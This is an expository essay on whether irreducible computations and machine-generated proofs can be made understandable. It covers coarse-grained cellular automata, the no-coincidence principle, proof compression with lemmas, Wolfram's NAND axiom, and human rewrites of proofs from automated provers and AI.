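An irreducible process can still be predictable if people accept less detail. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for something similar in all 256 of Wolfram's rules.

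They cut the row into blocks of equal length and assigned each possible block a single colour, which produced a coarse row with fewer cells. They then looked for a rule that would run this coarse row exactly right for every possible starting row. With blocks of three cells, for instance, running the original automaton for three steps and then coarsening the row had to give the same result as coarsening the row first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

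Rule 146 makes a cell black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Its behaviour looks random. Here it starts from nine black cells, with spaces to mark the blocks:

```
step 0   ... ### ### ### ...
step 1   ..# .## ### ##. #..
step 2   .#. ..# ### #.. .#.
step 3   #.# .#. ### .#. #.#
```

Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. Counted in blocks, three black blocks in a row have become one, as rule 128 predicts. The match holds for every starting row, so anyone can tell how long a solid region will survive. The coarse description leaves out the debris on either side. A change in the debris can spread through the fine pattern without limit, but it never alters what happens to the solid blocks.

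Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white. Song and Grochow used a much faster search to examine blocks of up to seven cells in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020). They found 56 new links between rules, but still found no coarse description for the same 16 rules. They had no method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block size, so rule 30 may still have one.

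The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the automata are, because some of the coarse descriptions contain almost no information. In Rule 110, which has been proved irreducible, the block white-black-white-black-white can appear only in the starting row. If we colour that block black and all other five-cell blocks white, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction is always right, but we learn from it only that one pattern never comes back. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, concede that this case is trivial. They also argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough, though some of their evidence is missing patterns like this one.

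Wolfram accepts that coarse descriptions exist. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, and that science consists largely of finding them, but he argues that the pockets may not involve features people care about. Automata show both outcomes. The coarse description of rule 110 answers a question that hardly anyone would ask. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. With blocks of two cells, its coarse description has three colours, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, much the same categories a driver would choose.

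Wolfram's example of a regularity in neural networks is the smooth curve that developers see when they plot a large network's errors during training. He doubts that such collective behaviour reveals how the network processes information, and compares it to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity. A useful account of a network needs regularities that help explain why it gives one answer and not another. We can't tell from the experiments with automata whether networks have such regularities.

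### Systems that are not typical

The claim that networks and proofs are typical computations must also account for how people choose them. Wolfram largely accepts this for mathematics. He thinks mathematicians seldom run into undecidability because they build each level of abstraction on results they have already proved, and that the fields they still find interesting tend to be those where people have found abstractions. A theorem that people have wanted to prove for a century is therefore not like one drawn at random. Wolfram's axiom is closer to a random draw, since he found it by testing 288,684 candidates of the same size.

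People choose the tasks for neural networks as well. The task of living for exactly 50 steps probably has few regularities that a rule array could use, but photographs and sentences are full of them, and a network that captures these regularities may contain parts that correspond to them. Wolfram himself suspected that the success of language models was a sign of general regularities in human language that nobody had clearly identified. Researchers have also explained some small trained networks completely, which shows that training can produce an intelligible mechanism, but not whether it does so in large networks.

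### Coincidences and reasons

Wolfram thinks his theorem about logic probably "just happens to be true". He compares it to a set of automata whose patterns all live for exactly 100 steps. He says most of them live that long "because they do", though one can begin to imagine a mechanism for a few.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that seems to suggest the opposite. He holds that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason, according to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain neural networks. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody had proved it when Gowers wrote. If the digit 3 made up 11% instead, they would look for a reason and expect to find one.

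Any proof is a kind of reason, so Gowers must mean a good reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a thousand-digit even number were an exception. The direct proof would subtract each smaller prime from it and show that the result is not prime, which would take more than 10⁹⁹⁵ clauses. This would prove the exception without giving a good reason for it. The paper therefore suggests a version of the principle in which outrageous coincidences have reasonably efficient proofs.

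Wolfram's automata are not outrageous coincidences in this sense, because a search that tries enough rules will find some that live for 100 steps. Hilton, who works on the principle at the Alignment Research Center, points out that ten bits can pick out one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1% chance of having some property, about ten will have it by luck, and the principle doesn't require a reason for any of them. So Wolfram and Gowers can both be right. Whether Wolfram's axiom needs a reason depends on how likely a random candidate was to work, which is hard to estimate.

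The Alignment Research Center used circuits, which transform strings of 0s and 1s, to make Gowers's idea precise. Its conjecture concerns circuits that act on strings of 3n digits and are reversible, meaning that the input can always be recovered from the output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of getting none would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits have none, and for some of these the reason is simple. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns the final zeros into ones.

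The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it because of some structure, which someone could write down as a hint of manageable length. A single fast program would check the hints, accepting at least one for every circuit with the property but none for 99% of random circuits. Without the 1% allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

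An earlier version used circuits that output 1 for every input. The group dropped it partly because a program could try a few random inputs without any hint. Such a test gives good evidence about what a circuit does, but it works equally well on a deliberately scrambled circuit. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) argues that a short proof would also show which properties of the circuit matter and which changes would preserve the result.

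A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center expects this to have a structural explanation too. But the conjecture would not give people the short account that Wolfram says is missing, because it allows a hint to grow with the circuit. The group thinks a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size would be enough, which could mean billions of symbols for a network with billions of weights. The group wants to use these explanations in automatic safety checks, and says it is not looking for ones that people can understand. Its later post *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than random testing can reveal.

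People who want to read the explanations themselves need a stronger assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly the hope that people can understand most of what trained networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer it as two conjectures and invite other researchers to make them precise and then prove them. That would involve defining what it means to understand "most" of a model's behaviour, and working out which explanations humans can understand but other kinds of intelligence cannot, and vice versa.

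## Lemmas and definitions as a way to shorten proofs

Even when a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. Mathematicians usually shorten proofs with lemmas, and with definitions that let them state those lemmas briefly. Logicians have worked out how much shorter this can make a proof. Programs can now invent lemmas and definitions too, so researchers can check whether a shorter proof is also easier to understand.

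### How much a lemma saves

Suppose a lemma's proof takes s steps and a larger proof needs the lemma k times. Without the lemma, the larger proof repeats those s steps k times. Proving the lemma once saves (k − 1) × s steps. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) uses this formula to rank lemmas. A lemma with a 50-step proof, used ten times, saves 450 steps. If we also count each use of the lemma as a step, the saving falls by k steps, to 440 in this example.

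Lemmas can save far more when they build on one another. Imagine a row of dominoes numbered from 0, with two axioms: domino 0 falls, and if domino x falls, so does domino x + 1. Proving from the axioms alone that domino 1,024 falls takes 1,024 steps. We can instead prove ten lemmas:

```
Lemma 1.   If x falls, x + 2 falls.       (axiom, twice)
Lemma 2.   If x falls, x + 4 falls.       (Lemma 1, twice)
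Lemma 3.   If x falls, x + 8 falls.       (Lemma 2, twice)
...
Lemma 10.  If x falls, x + 1,024 falls.   (Lemma 9, twice)
```

Proving the lemmas takes 20 steps, and applying Lemma 10 to domino 0 takes one more. Each extra lemma adds two steps and doubles the distance, so we can reach domino 2¹⁰⁰ in 201 steps, compared with more than 10³⁰ without lemmas.

Yet removing any one of these lemmas would not lengthen the proof. Without Lemma 5, for example, we would prove Lemma 6 by using Lemma 4 four times, which takes as many steps as proving Lemma 5 and then using it twice. The saving comes from the whole chain, so a formula that scores each lemma separately can miss it.

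Real libraries of mathematics shorten proofs on this scale. The main library of the Metamath proof system contains about 44,000 theorems. One easy theorem is that the number after a whole number is never zero. Wernhard counts 3,647 steps in its proof if each repeated part is written only once, and 2.53 × 10²² if each part is written out every time it is used. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, calculate that a typical proof in the core of the library would expand to a size of around 10⁵⁴.

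### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut". In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing the cuts from a proof of length n can lengthen it by more than any tower of exponentials whose height is fixed in advance, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

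Adding a definition to the domino example, along with ordinary facts about addition and powers of 2, shows where the tower comes from. Call x a "jump" if, for every y, domino y + 2ˣ falls whenever domino y falls. Then 0 is a jump, because 2⁰ = 1 and each domino knocks over the next. If x is a jump, so is x + 1, because moving 2ˣ places twice is the same as moving 2ˣ⁺¹ places. So jumps follow the same pattern as falling dominoes, starting at 0 and continuing from each number to the next.

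We can therefore repeat the trick. A number x is a second-level jump if, whenever y is a jump, y + 2ˣ is also a jump. The same argument shows that 0 is a second-level jump and that if x is a second-level jump, so is x + 1. We define third-level jumps from second-level ones in the same way, and so on.

With five levels, 0 is a jump at both the fifth and fourth levels, so 0 + 2⁰ = 1 is a fourth-level jump. Since 0 is also a third-level jump, so is 0 + 2¹ = 2. Repeating this step shows that 2² = 4 is a second-level jump and 2⁴ = 16 is an ordinary jump, so domino 2¹⁶ = 65,536 falls. A sixth level would add only a few steps, but it would prove that domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ falls, a number with 19,729 digits.

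The first set of lemmas were only about longer and longer falls. The tower required a new concept that appears in neither the axioms nor the result. So the largest reductions in proof length can depend on someone thinking of a good definition, and the statement of a theorem gives no indication of what that definition should be.

### The proof of Wolfram's axiom

The computer-generated proof that Wolfram could not explain already uses hundreds of lemmas. It starts from one axiom:

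```
((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c
```

We can read the dot as NAND, an operation whose result is false only when both of its inputs are true. There are only eight ways to make a, b and c true or false, so anyone can check that the equation holds for NAND. It is harder to show that every law of basic logic follows from this equation alone. The proof derives three axioms that Henry Sheffer published in 1913, which logicians already knew were sufficient to derive all of these laws.

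Wolfram was probably the first to prove this, in early 2000 by his own account. After he sent McCune, Veroff and colleagues a list of 25 candidate axioms, they reported their own proof of the axiom's mirror image in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (2002). They also proved that no shorter axiom would work.

Wolfram's current version of the proof has 307 steps and fills about 30 pages. He concentrated on the 104 steps that establish the commutative law, a · b = b · a, because much of the hard work is done by that point.

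Some steps only replace part of one lemma using another, but more than half of the lemmas need a harder operation, which Wolfram calls bisubstitution. A simpler equation, (x · y) · x = y, shows how it works. Replacing x with u · v and y with u gives ((u · v) · u) · (u · v) = u. The first part, (u · v) · u, has the same form as the left side of the original equation, so it equals v. Replacing it with v gives a new lemma, v · (u · v) = u. Wolfram's proof begins by combining his axiom with itself in this way, but the axiom is more complicated, and even the first step is hard to follow.

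Without the lemmas, proving the commutative law takes 83,314 applications of the axiom. Near the middle of the proof, the expression that starts as a · b reaches a size of 63,245 before shrinking to b · a. The lemmas make the proof about 800 times shorter, but a reader can't learn from them why it works.

### Attempts to make it readable

In a 2025 essay, Wolfram challenges readers to find a version of the proof that a person can follow and reproduce, ideally with a moment of insight. He had considered offering a prize for this in 2018, but did not see how anyone could judge the entries objectively. He suggested a one-hour video explaining the proof to a typical mathematician, but admitted that this was still subjective.

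Wolfram first looked for better notation. If · is NAND, a · a means "not a" and (a · b) · (a · b) means "a and b", so some combinations already have familiar names. He listed the combinations that appear most often in the lemmas, but concluded that naming them would neither compress the proof much nor make it clearer. He also looked for recurring groups of steps that a more powerful rule of inference could replace, but the groups that led to different lemmas had little in common.

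Wolfram then looked for lemmas worth learning. He had software prove 1,341 theorems about NAND from the axiom. The proofs used about 200,000 lemmas in total, but only about 1,200 different ones, and 49 of these appeared in every proof. The 49 shared lemmas were long expressions that came at the beginning of each proof, and different proofs used them in different ways. When he supplied all 49 as extra axioms, the proof of the commutative law shrank to 51 lemmas and used only five of the 49, but it was no easier to understand.

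Adding axioms that people recognise worked better, at least for shortening proofs. One theorem took 56 steps from the original axiom. Adding the commutative law reduced this to 18 steps, and adding another lemma reduced it to nine, none of which used the original axiom directly. Wolfram still found the steps in the nine-step proof "remarkably hard to follow", especially those that used bisubstitution, a difficulty that a step count misses because it weights every step equally.

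Wolfram also tried to work out what each lemma was about by looking at which operations satisfied it. If the dot combines two truth values, it has 16 possible truth tables. The axiom is true for only two of them, NAND and NOR. The commutative law is true for eight, since it only requires that swapping the inputs make no difference. Every lemma in between must be true for NAND and NOR, but it may also be true for other tables. Wolfram hoped these sets of tables would show how the proof moved from one subject to another, but he found complicated sets with no obvious relationship, and tables with three values were no clearer.

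A much shorter proof may exist. Wolfram tested the software by generating 5,062 lemmas that each follow from the axiom in two steps, then using the software to prove them. Its proofs usually took four steps, and one took 15. Results also vary with the software version. In 2018 the same function took 504 steps to derive just one of Sheffer's three axioms.

McCune and colleagues printed a 66-step proof for a different axiom that is as long as Wolfram's. The proof reaches the commutative law in its twentieth line. This suggests that the 307 steps in Wolfram's proof are a poor guide to the length of the shortest possible one. It doesn't show that his axiom has a proof of about 66 steps, because programs count steps differently and the other axiom may be easier to work with. Like Wolfram's proof, the 66-step proof is just a list of equations, and it contains no more explanation.

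Finally, Wolfram tried the language models of early 2025. When he asked them for a proof, they typically made basic mistakes, such as assuming that (a · b) · c equals a · (b · c), which is false for NAND. When he gave them the finished proof, they described the problem well but could not explain the details. He also asked whether any lemmas matched known results elsewhere in mathematics, and they suggested several subjects, including Moufang loops (a kind of algebra in which brackets matter), but none seemed to fit. These trials are out of date, since they came almost two years before an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. No one seems to have published a later attempt on Wolfram's challenge, so it is unclear how current models would do.

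### Definitions and lemmas invented by programs

Wolfram chose what to name by looking at one family of proofs. Other researchers have tried to automate the choice. In 2010 Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban wrote a program that shortened proofs by inventing definitions. It searched the formulas for recurring patterns and named each one, as one might define "not a" to avoid writing a · a. According to Wernhard and Zombori, the three researchers observed that such definitions rarely interested mathematicians and that having to learn them was a heavy burden on readers.

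Wernhard and Zombori thought the problem might lie in compressing the formulas, so they compressed the reasoning instead. They took 17 theorems from Metamath and expanded their proofs until no lemmas were left, which gave a total size of about 5 × 10²². A program then repeatedly found the most common pair of adjacent inferences and gave it a name. It also deleted names that didn't make the proofs smaller. Each remaining name stood for a piece of reasoning and therefore for the lemma it proved.

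The program produced 534 lemmas and theorems. Not counting the original 17, 34% of their statements were already in the human library. Wernhard and Zombori take this as evidence that compressing the structure of proofs tends to find interesting lemmas. That may be too generous, because people had written the original proofs. Expanding a proof removes the names of its lemmas but leaves the repeated patterns that those lemmas created, so the program was partly recovering structure that people had put there. It also compressed the proofs less than people had, producing a version about 30% larger than the original.

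Wernhard's later experiment avoids this problem. He had a program generate many proofs from three axioms of logic, without aiming for a particular theorem. He then compressed the proofs and ranked the resulting lemmas by how much they shortened the proofs. Half of the top 64 lemmas in one list matched theorems that people had put in Metamath's library. So compression can find statements that people consider worth recording, even when no person wrote the proofs. For short lists, however, ranking the lemmas by how simple their statements were matched the library better than ranking them by how much they shortened the proofs.

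The lemmas also helped other programs. Wernhard tested the automated prover Vampire on 1,374 theorems from the library. It proved 74% of them from the axioms alone and 94% after he added 100 of the new lemmas. E, another strong prover, solved slightly fewer theorems with the same 100 lemmas, so even among programs, whether a lemma helps depends on which one uses it.

### Which theorems people name

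Wolfram found a simple rule that predicts which theorems people name in one small field, basic logic. He listed the true statements about AND, OR and NOT, starting with the shortest, and crossed out every statement that followed from the ones before it. The 14 that remained match almost exactly the theorems that logic textbooks name. He had expected the textbooks' choices to be mostly historical accidents.

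The same rule also gives sensible results for NAND. The first theorem it selects is the commutative law, and others are versions of familiar laws such as double negation. Ranking lemmas by how often the software used them gave a very different list. In the proofs of the first thousand NAND theorems, the most frequently used lemma was a · a = a · ((a · a) · a), which doesn't seem to have a name. Adding the commutative law often shortened these proofs by nearly 100 steps, while adding double negation sometimes made them longer.

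These 14 theorems are the best evidence that a mechanical rule can find what people would want to name. But once the list contains enough statements to imply all the others, nothing else counts as new under the rule. Most famous theorems in mathematics are valuable instead because they follow from what people already accept, but only by a difficult or surprising argument. Wolfram suggests extending the rule to count a theorem as new if its proof is more complex than some limit, though the result would then depend on the limit chosen.

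### Compression and understanding

The formula for a lemma's saving leaves out the time a reader spends learning it. If learning a lemma takes as much effort as c ordinary steps, it is worth learning only when (k − 1) × s is greater than c. Here k should also count the reader's uses of the lemma in other proofs. The commutative law has a small c and a large k, because most readers already know it and will use it again in many subjects. Most of the 49 lemmas in Wolfram's proofs are long and unfamiliar, which makes c large, and they have no known use outside that family of proofs, which limits k.

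Medieval students memorised names such as Barbara and Celarent for valid forms of argument. Wolfram imagines people learning pieces of his proof in the same way, but sees little point in this unless the pieces connect to ideas that are useful elsewhere.

People also keep lemmas that don't shorten the library. Wernhard and Zombori examined 27,233 theorems in the core of Metamath's library and found that 12% make the library longer, even though other proofs cite them. Another 10% make no difference to its length. Some of these theorems may exist to break a long proof into manageable parts, and others restate a known fact in the form a particular subject needs. A program could make the library 7% smaller by adding its own lemmas, but most of the best-ranked new lemmas just joined two existing theorems. Authors sometimes accept extra length to help readers, as in the readable edition of the Riemann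 proof.

It is also unclear how many new concepts a person would have to learn. Wolfram reports that citations of theorems in mathematics papers, led by the central limit theorem, closely follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. He guesses that the same pattern holds for the unfamiliar lemmas in machine proofs and the distinctions inside neural networks, so that learning a few would help but there would always be more to learn.

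Metamath gives this guess some support. Half of the theorems in its core are cited about three times or fewer, while the most popular is cited 63,198 times. The citation counts of the more heavily cited theorems fit a power law, of which Zipf's law is one case. But Wernhard and Zombori found much the same pattern in the lemmas their program generated, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the common lemmas mean anything to people.

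If Wolfram's guess is right, the first few concepts would be by far the most useful. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and their use follows Zipf's law exactly. The ten most common would account for 30% of all uses, the top 100 for 53%, and the top 1,000 for 76%. But a proof usually depends on several concepts. If it used ten, chosen independently at these frequencies, a reader who knew the top 1,000 would have about a 7% chance of knowing all ten.

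## Machine proofs that people have rewritten

Nobody seems to have explained the proof of Wolfram's axiom, but people have made several other machine proofs much easier to follow. The best-documented case began in May 2025 with *A (semi)-autoformalization challenge*, in which Tao (2025) asked for a new proof of one small result in algebra.

### Tao's challenge

The result came from the Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in 2024 to work out which simple algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members of a set to give a member of the same set. The challenge involved two of them:

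```
Law 650:   x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))
Law 448:   x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)))
```

The theorem is that every operation that obeys law 650 also obeys law 448. The automated prover Vampire took 3.6 seconds to prove it, compared with 0.003 seconds for another implication that Tao had discussed. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) count 62 steps in Vampire's proof and call it unintelligible. Tao invited people to find another proof by hand, by machine or by both.

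Two days later Michael Kinyon, a mathematician who relies on automated provers in his research, posted a 27-step proof that established more than Tao had asked for. Kinyon showed that x ◇ y = x, so an operation that obeys law 650 returns whatever is on its left. Law 448 follows because both its sides start with x. More generally, law 650 implies another law exactly when that law's two sides start with the same letter, which a reader can check at a glance.

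### Shortening a proof by searching again

Kinyon used a method from his earlier paper, *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018). An automated prover stops at the first proof it finds, which in his experience is never a simple one. The prover repeatedly takes an equation off a waiting list and combines it with those it took earlier. The order in which it takes them largely determines which proof it finds. Kinyon therefore feeds the steps of the first proof back in as hints, and the prover gives priority to any equation that matches one. The new order usually leads to a different proof, often a shorter one.

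Kinyon also limits how many symbols an equation may have, which forces the prover to find a way around its longest steps. In the paper's example, the first proof had 470 steps and an equation with 87 symbols. One round of hints reduced it to 265 steps and another to 236. When he banned new equations with more than 48 symbols, the proof fell to 192 steps. A limit of 40 lengthened it to 216 steps, but he kept lowering the limit and reached 150 steps with a limit of 24. Below that limit, the prover found no proof.

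Kinyon considers more than length when judging a proof's simplicity. Along the way he had one proof with 192 steps and another with 195 steps but noticeably shorter equations, and he left open which was simpler. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* adds that a proof can be simpler because it avoids a powerful lemma, so the reader doesn't have to master that lemma's proof.

Kondylidou and colleagues automated a different approach in a tool called Krympa. It starts from Vampire's proof and treats each intermediate equation as a separate problem. It runs Vampire and a second prover, Twee, on each equation, first with only the original law and then with the earlier equations as well. It also replaces parts of the equation with new variables, in case a more general statement has a shorter proof. Finally, it searches for the best proof of the goal from the law through two chosen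 lemmas, combining parts of both provers' proofs.

For Tao's problem, Krympa produced a 20-step proof, with 13 steps from Twee and seven from Vampire. The combination did far better than either prover alone; Twee's own proof had 137 steps. Kondylidou and colleagues then ran Krympa on 1,431 implications from the project. Most already had short proofs, and the average length fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. For the 117 proofs with at least 15 steps, the average fell from 26.3 to 11.4. The largest reduction was from 151 steps to ten. One lemma in that proof, x ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ y)) = y, is short enough to remember.

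### One lemma in two notations

Bruno Le Floch, a contributor to the project, answered Tao with a three-page proof written for people. He spent about six hours getting a version that Lean accepted, five and a half hours cleaning it up, and two more making it readable. Like Kinyon, he relied on the prover Prover9, giving it intermediate results as assumptions or goals.

Le Floch also introduced new notation. He defined f(x, y) as x ◇ (y ◇ x), which turns law 650 into

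```
x ◇ f(y, z ◇ x) = x
```

In words, combining x with f(y, w) leaves x unchanged, whatever y is, as long as w has the form "something ◇ x". We can now prove one of his first lemmas in a few lines:

```
Lemma.   f(x, y ◇ w) ◇ f(z, w) = f(x, y ◇ w)

Proof.   Write A for f(x, y ◇ w).
         Law 650 gives  w ◇ A = w.
         Law 650 also gives  A ◇ f(z, w ◇ A) = A.
         Replace w ◇ A with w:  A ◇ f(z, w) = A.
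```

Krympa's proof starts with exactly the same lemma and derives it in the same way. Without f, and with the letters changed to match, it looks like this:

```
x ◇ ((y ◇ w) ◇ x) = (x ◇ ((y ◇ w) ◇ x)) ◇ (z ◇ (w ◇ z))
```

Here the reader has to notice that the same long expression appears on both sides, and that the last bracket has the same shape as the law. This gets harder as the proof goes on. Another pattern, x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ x), which Le Floch had named g(x, y), appears throughout the second half of Krympa's proof. Kondylidou and colleagues abbreviate it to T in one lemma, but one line of the version they posted in January 2026 still contains 27 letters (66 without the abbreviation). In Le Floch's notation, their ninth lemma is just f(x, g(y, z)) = x.

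The three replies have similar numbers of steps. Kondylidou and colleagues count 24 in Kinyon's proof and consider Le Floch's about as long as their own. So the number of steps can't explain why Le Floch's is easier to read. Comparing his proof with Krympa's, Le Floch concluded that "the main readability improvement" came from keeping the expressions short. He credited this partly to the notation and partly to the low limit on expression length that he had probably set in Prover9. Kinyon had also noticed the pattern x ◇ (y ◇ x), but he hadn't named it because his proof was already short.

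Le Floch also suggested making some lemmas less general. One of Krympa's lemmas has six variables, but the proof uses it only once, in a case where four would be enough. The extra generality doesn't hinder the program, but it gives a reader two more variables to keep track of.

### Notation for the Robbins problem

A much older problem shows that notation can also remove steps from a proof. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the laws say that order and grouping make no difference to +, which we can read as "or". The third, where n means "not", is

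```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

The question stayed open until October 1996, when William McCune's prover EQP showed that the three laws are enough. *Robbins Algebra* explains that the program proved a condition mathematicians already knew would settle the question. Others soon tried to make the proof readable. Mathesis Universalis (1997) lists a version prepared with ILF, a system that restructures the output of automated provers, and in 1998 Ingo Dahn published a revision for human readers.

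Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, went further and changed the notation for the whole subject. In box notation, we draw a box around x to mean "not x", and put x and y side by side to mean "x or y". If we type the boxes as square brackets, as *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics* suggests, the third law becomes

```
[[x y] [x [y]]] = x
```

Objects drawn next to each other on a page have no fixed order or grouping, so the first two laws are built into the drawing. The boxes therefore remove every step that only swaps or regroups terms, whereas Le Floch's f names a recurring expression.

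Kauffman says this change lets people into an area of mathematics that had been accessible only to computers. The paper fills in the details of the proof, so the notation clearly worked for Kauffman. But other readers have to become fluent in the boxes before they benefit, and it is hard to tell how many would think a single theorem worth the effort.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths proof

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two problems than many researchers assumed were possible. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the paper lowers its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

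Claude found the central algorithm without human input, in a session that produced 16 million tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who set out to understand and simplify it. They kept its main idea but changed the presentation and the numerical settings. They also replaced the method Claude had devised for translating one problem into another with translations that specialists already knew. They left out versions with slightly better exponents because those were much more complicated.

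They also avoided the language of tensors, which specialists normally use for algorithms of this kind, because some readers don't know it and because it often hides, by design, details that the new argument depends on. One such detail is which intermediate results each part of the answer needs. An abstraction that had been useful to the field for other purposes would therefore have made this proof harder to understand.

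The known translations reduce both problems to multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Each entry of the answer combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other, and only some of the entries matter. Fast methods calculate all the entries together, using many intermediate products. The new algorithm calculates only the products needed for the entries that matter, and it saves time because many entries share the same products.

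Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, soon reduced this sharing to one explicit rule. Suppose we want p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. For j = 1, 2 and 3, calculate

```
(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ  =  (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ
```

We then add the three results and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). The subtraction removes all the terms in (x₁ + x₂). The terms in x₁ cancel because q₁, q₂ and q₃ add up to zero. Since p₃ = 0, only p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ is left.

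This takes seven multiplications instead of two. But because the x's and y's can be anything, Karingula and Lovett choose them so that many entries share the first six products. Only the seventh, the one we subtract, is specific to a single entry. If each shared product is used in 81 entries, the smallest number their proof allows, there are only about 7% as many shared products as entries.

A reader can check this rule with school algebra and see where the saving comes from. The theorem is weaker, since Karingula and Lovett's exponents are closer to 2 and 3 than the original ones, but this hardly matters to someone who wants to know why the old assumptions were false.

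Alman and Vassilevska Williams were unusually well prepared to understand Claude's algorithm because they had already tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success, and could see what was new about this one. They finished their paper before Anthropic's model checked its main results in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was certified first, and mathematicians are still working to understand it.

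### Measures of readability and tests on readers

Readers also have to remember earlier results until the proof uses them. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) compare this to a lecture in which each result stays on the chalkboard until the lecturer no longer needs it. They count the results on the board after every step, add up the counts, and look for a way to reorder the same steps that lowers the total.

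Suppose E follows from A and D, and D follows from B and C. If we write them in the order A, B, C, D, E, the board holds 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 results, for a total of 9. If we leave A until just before we need it, the order is B, C, D, A, E and the counts are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. It generally helps to work through the longest branch of an argument first, so that results from the shorter branches don't stay on the board in the meantime.

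Lindsay and colleagues reordered 47,248 proofs from Metamath's main library. One of their best methods reduced the total by an average of 14% in proofs that use each result only once, and by 25% in the others. The library's proof that there are infinitely many primes introduces one fact in its first step and doesn't use it until step 48. The new order moves that fact to step 47, and the total for the whole proof drops from 224 to 137.

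However, the measure counts each result as one item and so ignores its length, the feature Le Floch thought mattered most. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that future work give more weight to longer expressions.

They tested their orderings by calculation and didn't test them on readers. Kondylidou and colleagues didn't test readers either, and say only that Krympa's proofs are "arguably easier to understand". Le Floch's verdict is the opinion of one expert comparing a rival proof with his own. There have been some experiments with people. Lindsay and colleagues cite work by Karol Pąk on how the order of steps affects readability. Timothy Gowers, who helped build the program described in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), asked readers of his blog to compare its proofs with students' work and guess which ones the program had written. This tested whether the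 proofs looked human, but didn't measure whether people understood them.

There is even less evidence about how well language models explain formal proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with writing and figures, and Karingula and Lovett refined their explanation with ChatGPT and Codex. But in both cases experts directed the work and took responsibility for the text, so these examples don't show what readers would learn from an explanation written by a model alone.

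A better test would ask questions that people can answer only if they understand the proof. For instance, we could give one group Krympa's proof and another group Le Floch's, and ask both groups whether law 650 also implies (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (z ◇ y). Anyone who has understood that the operation returns its left input will say yes immediately. The same test could compare explanations written by people with those written by language models.

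### What the successes share

In each successful case, someone decided what the reader needed to see and gave up something else for it. Le Floch gave up generality in his lemmas, and Karingula and Lovett accepted weaker exponents. A program that only minimises the number of steps does not account for these trade-offs, but it can still supply many proofs to choose from, as Prover9 did for Kinyon and Le Floch.

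Comparing several proofs can also reveal an idea that is hard to see in any one of them. *Commutativity theorems for groups and semigroups* (2017) describes a theorem that the researchers could not state in Prover9, because it involved powers such as xᵖ for an arbitrary whole number p. They gave the program special cases instead and noticed a pattern in the proofs, which led them to a lemma that contained the essential idea. They then realised that the theorem held for a wider class of algebras than they had first considered.

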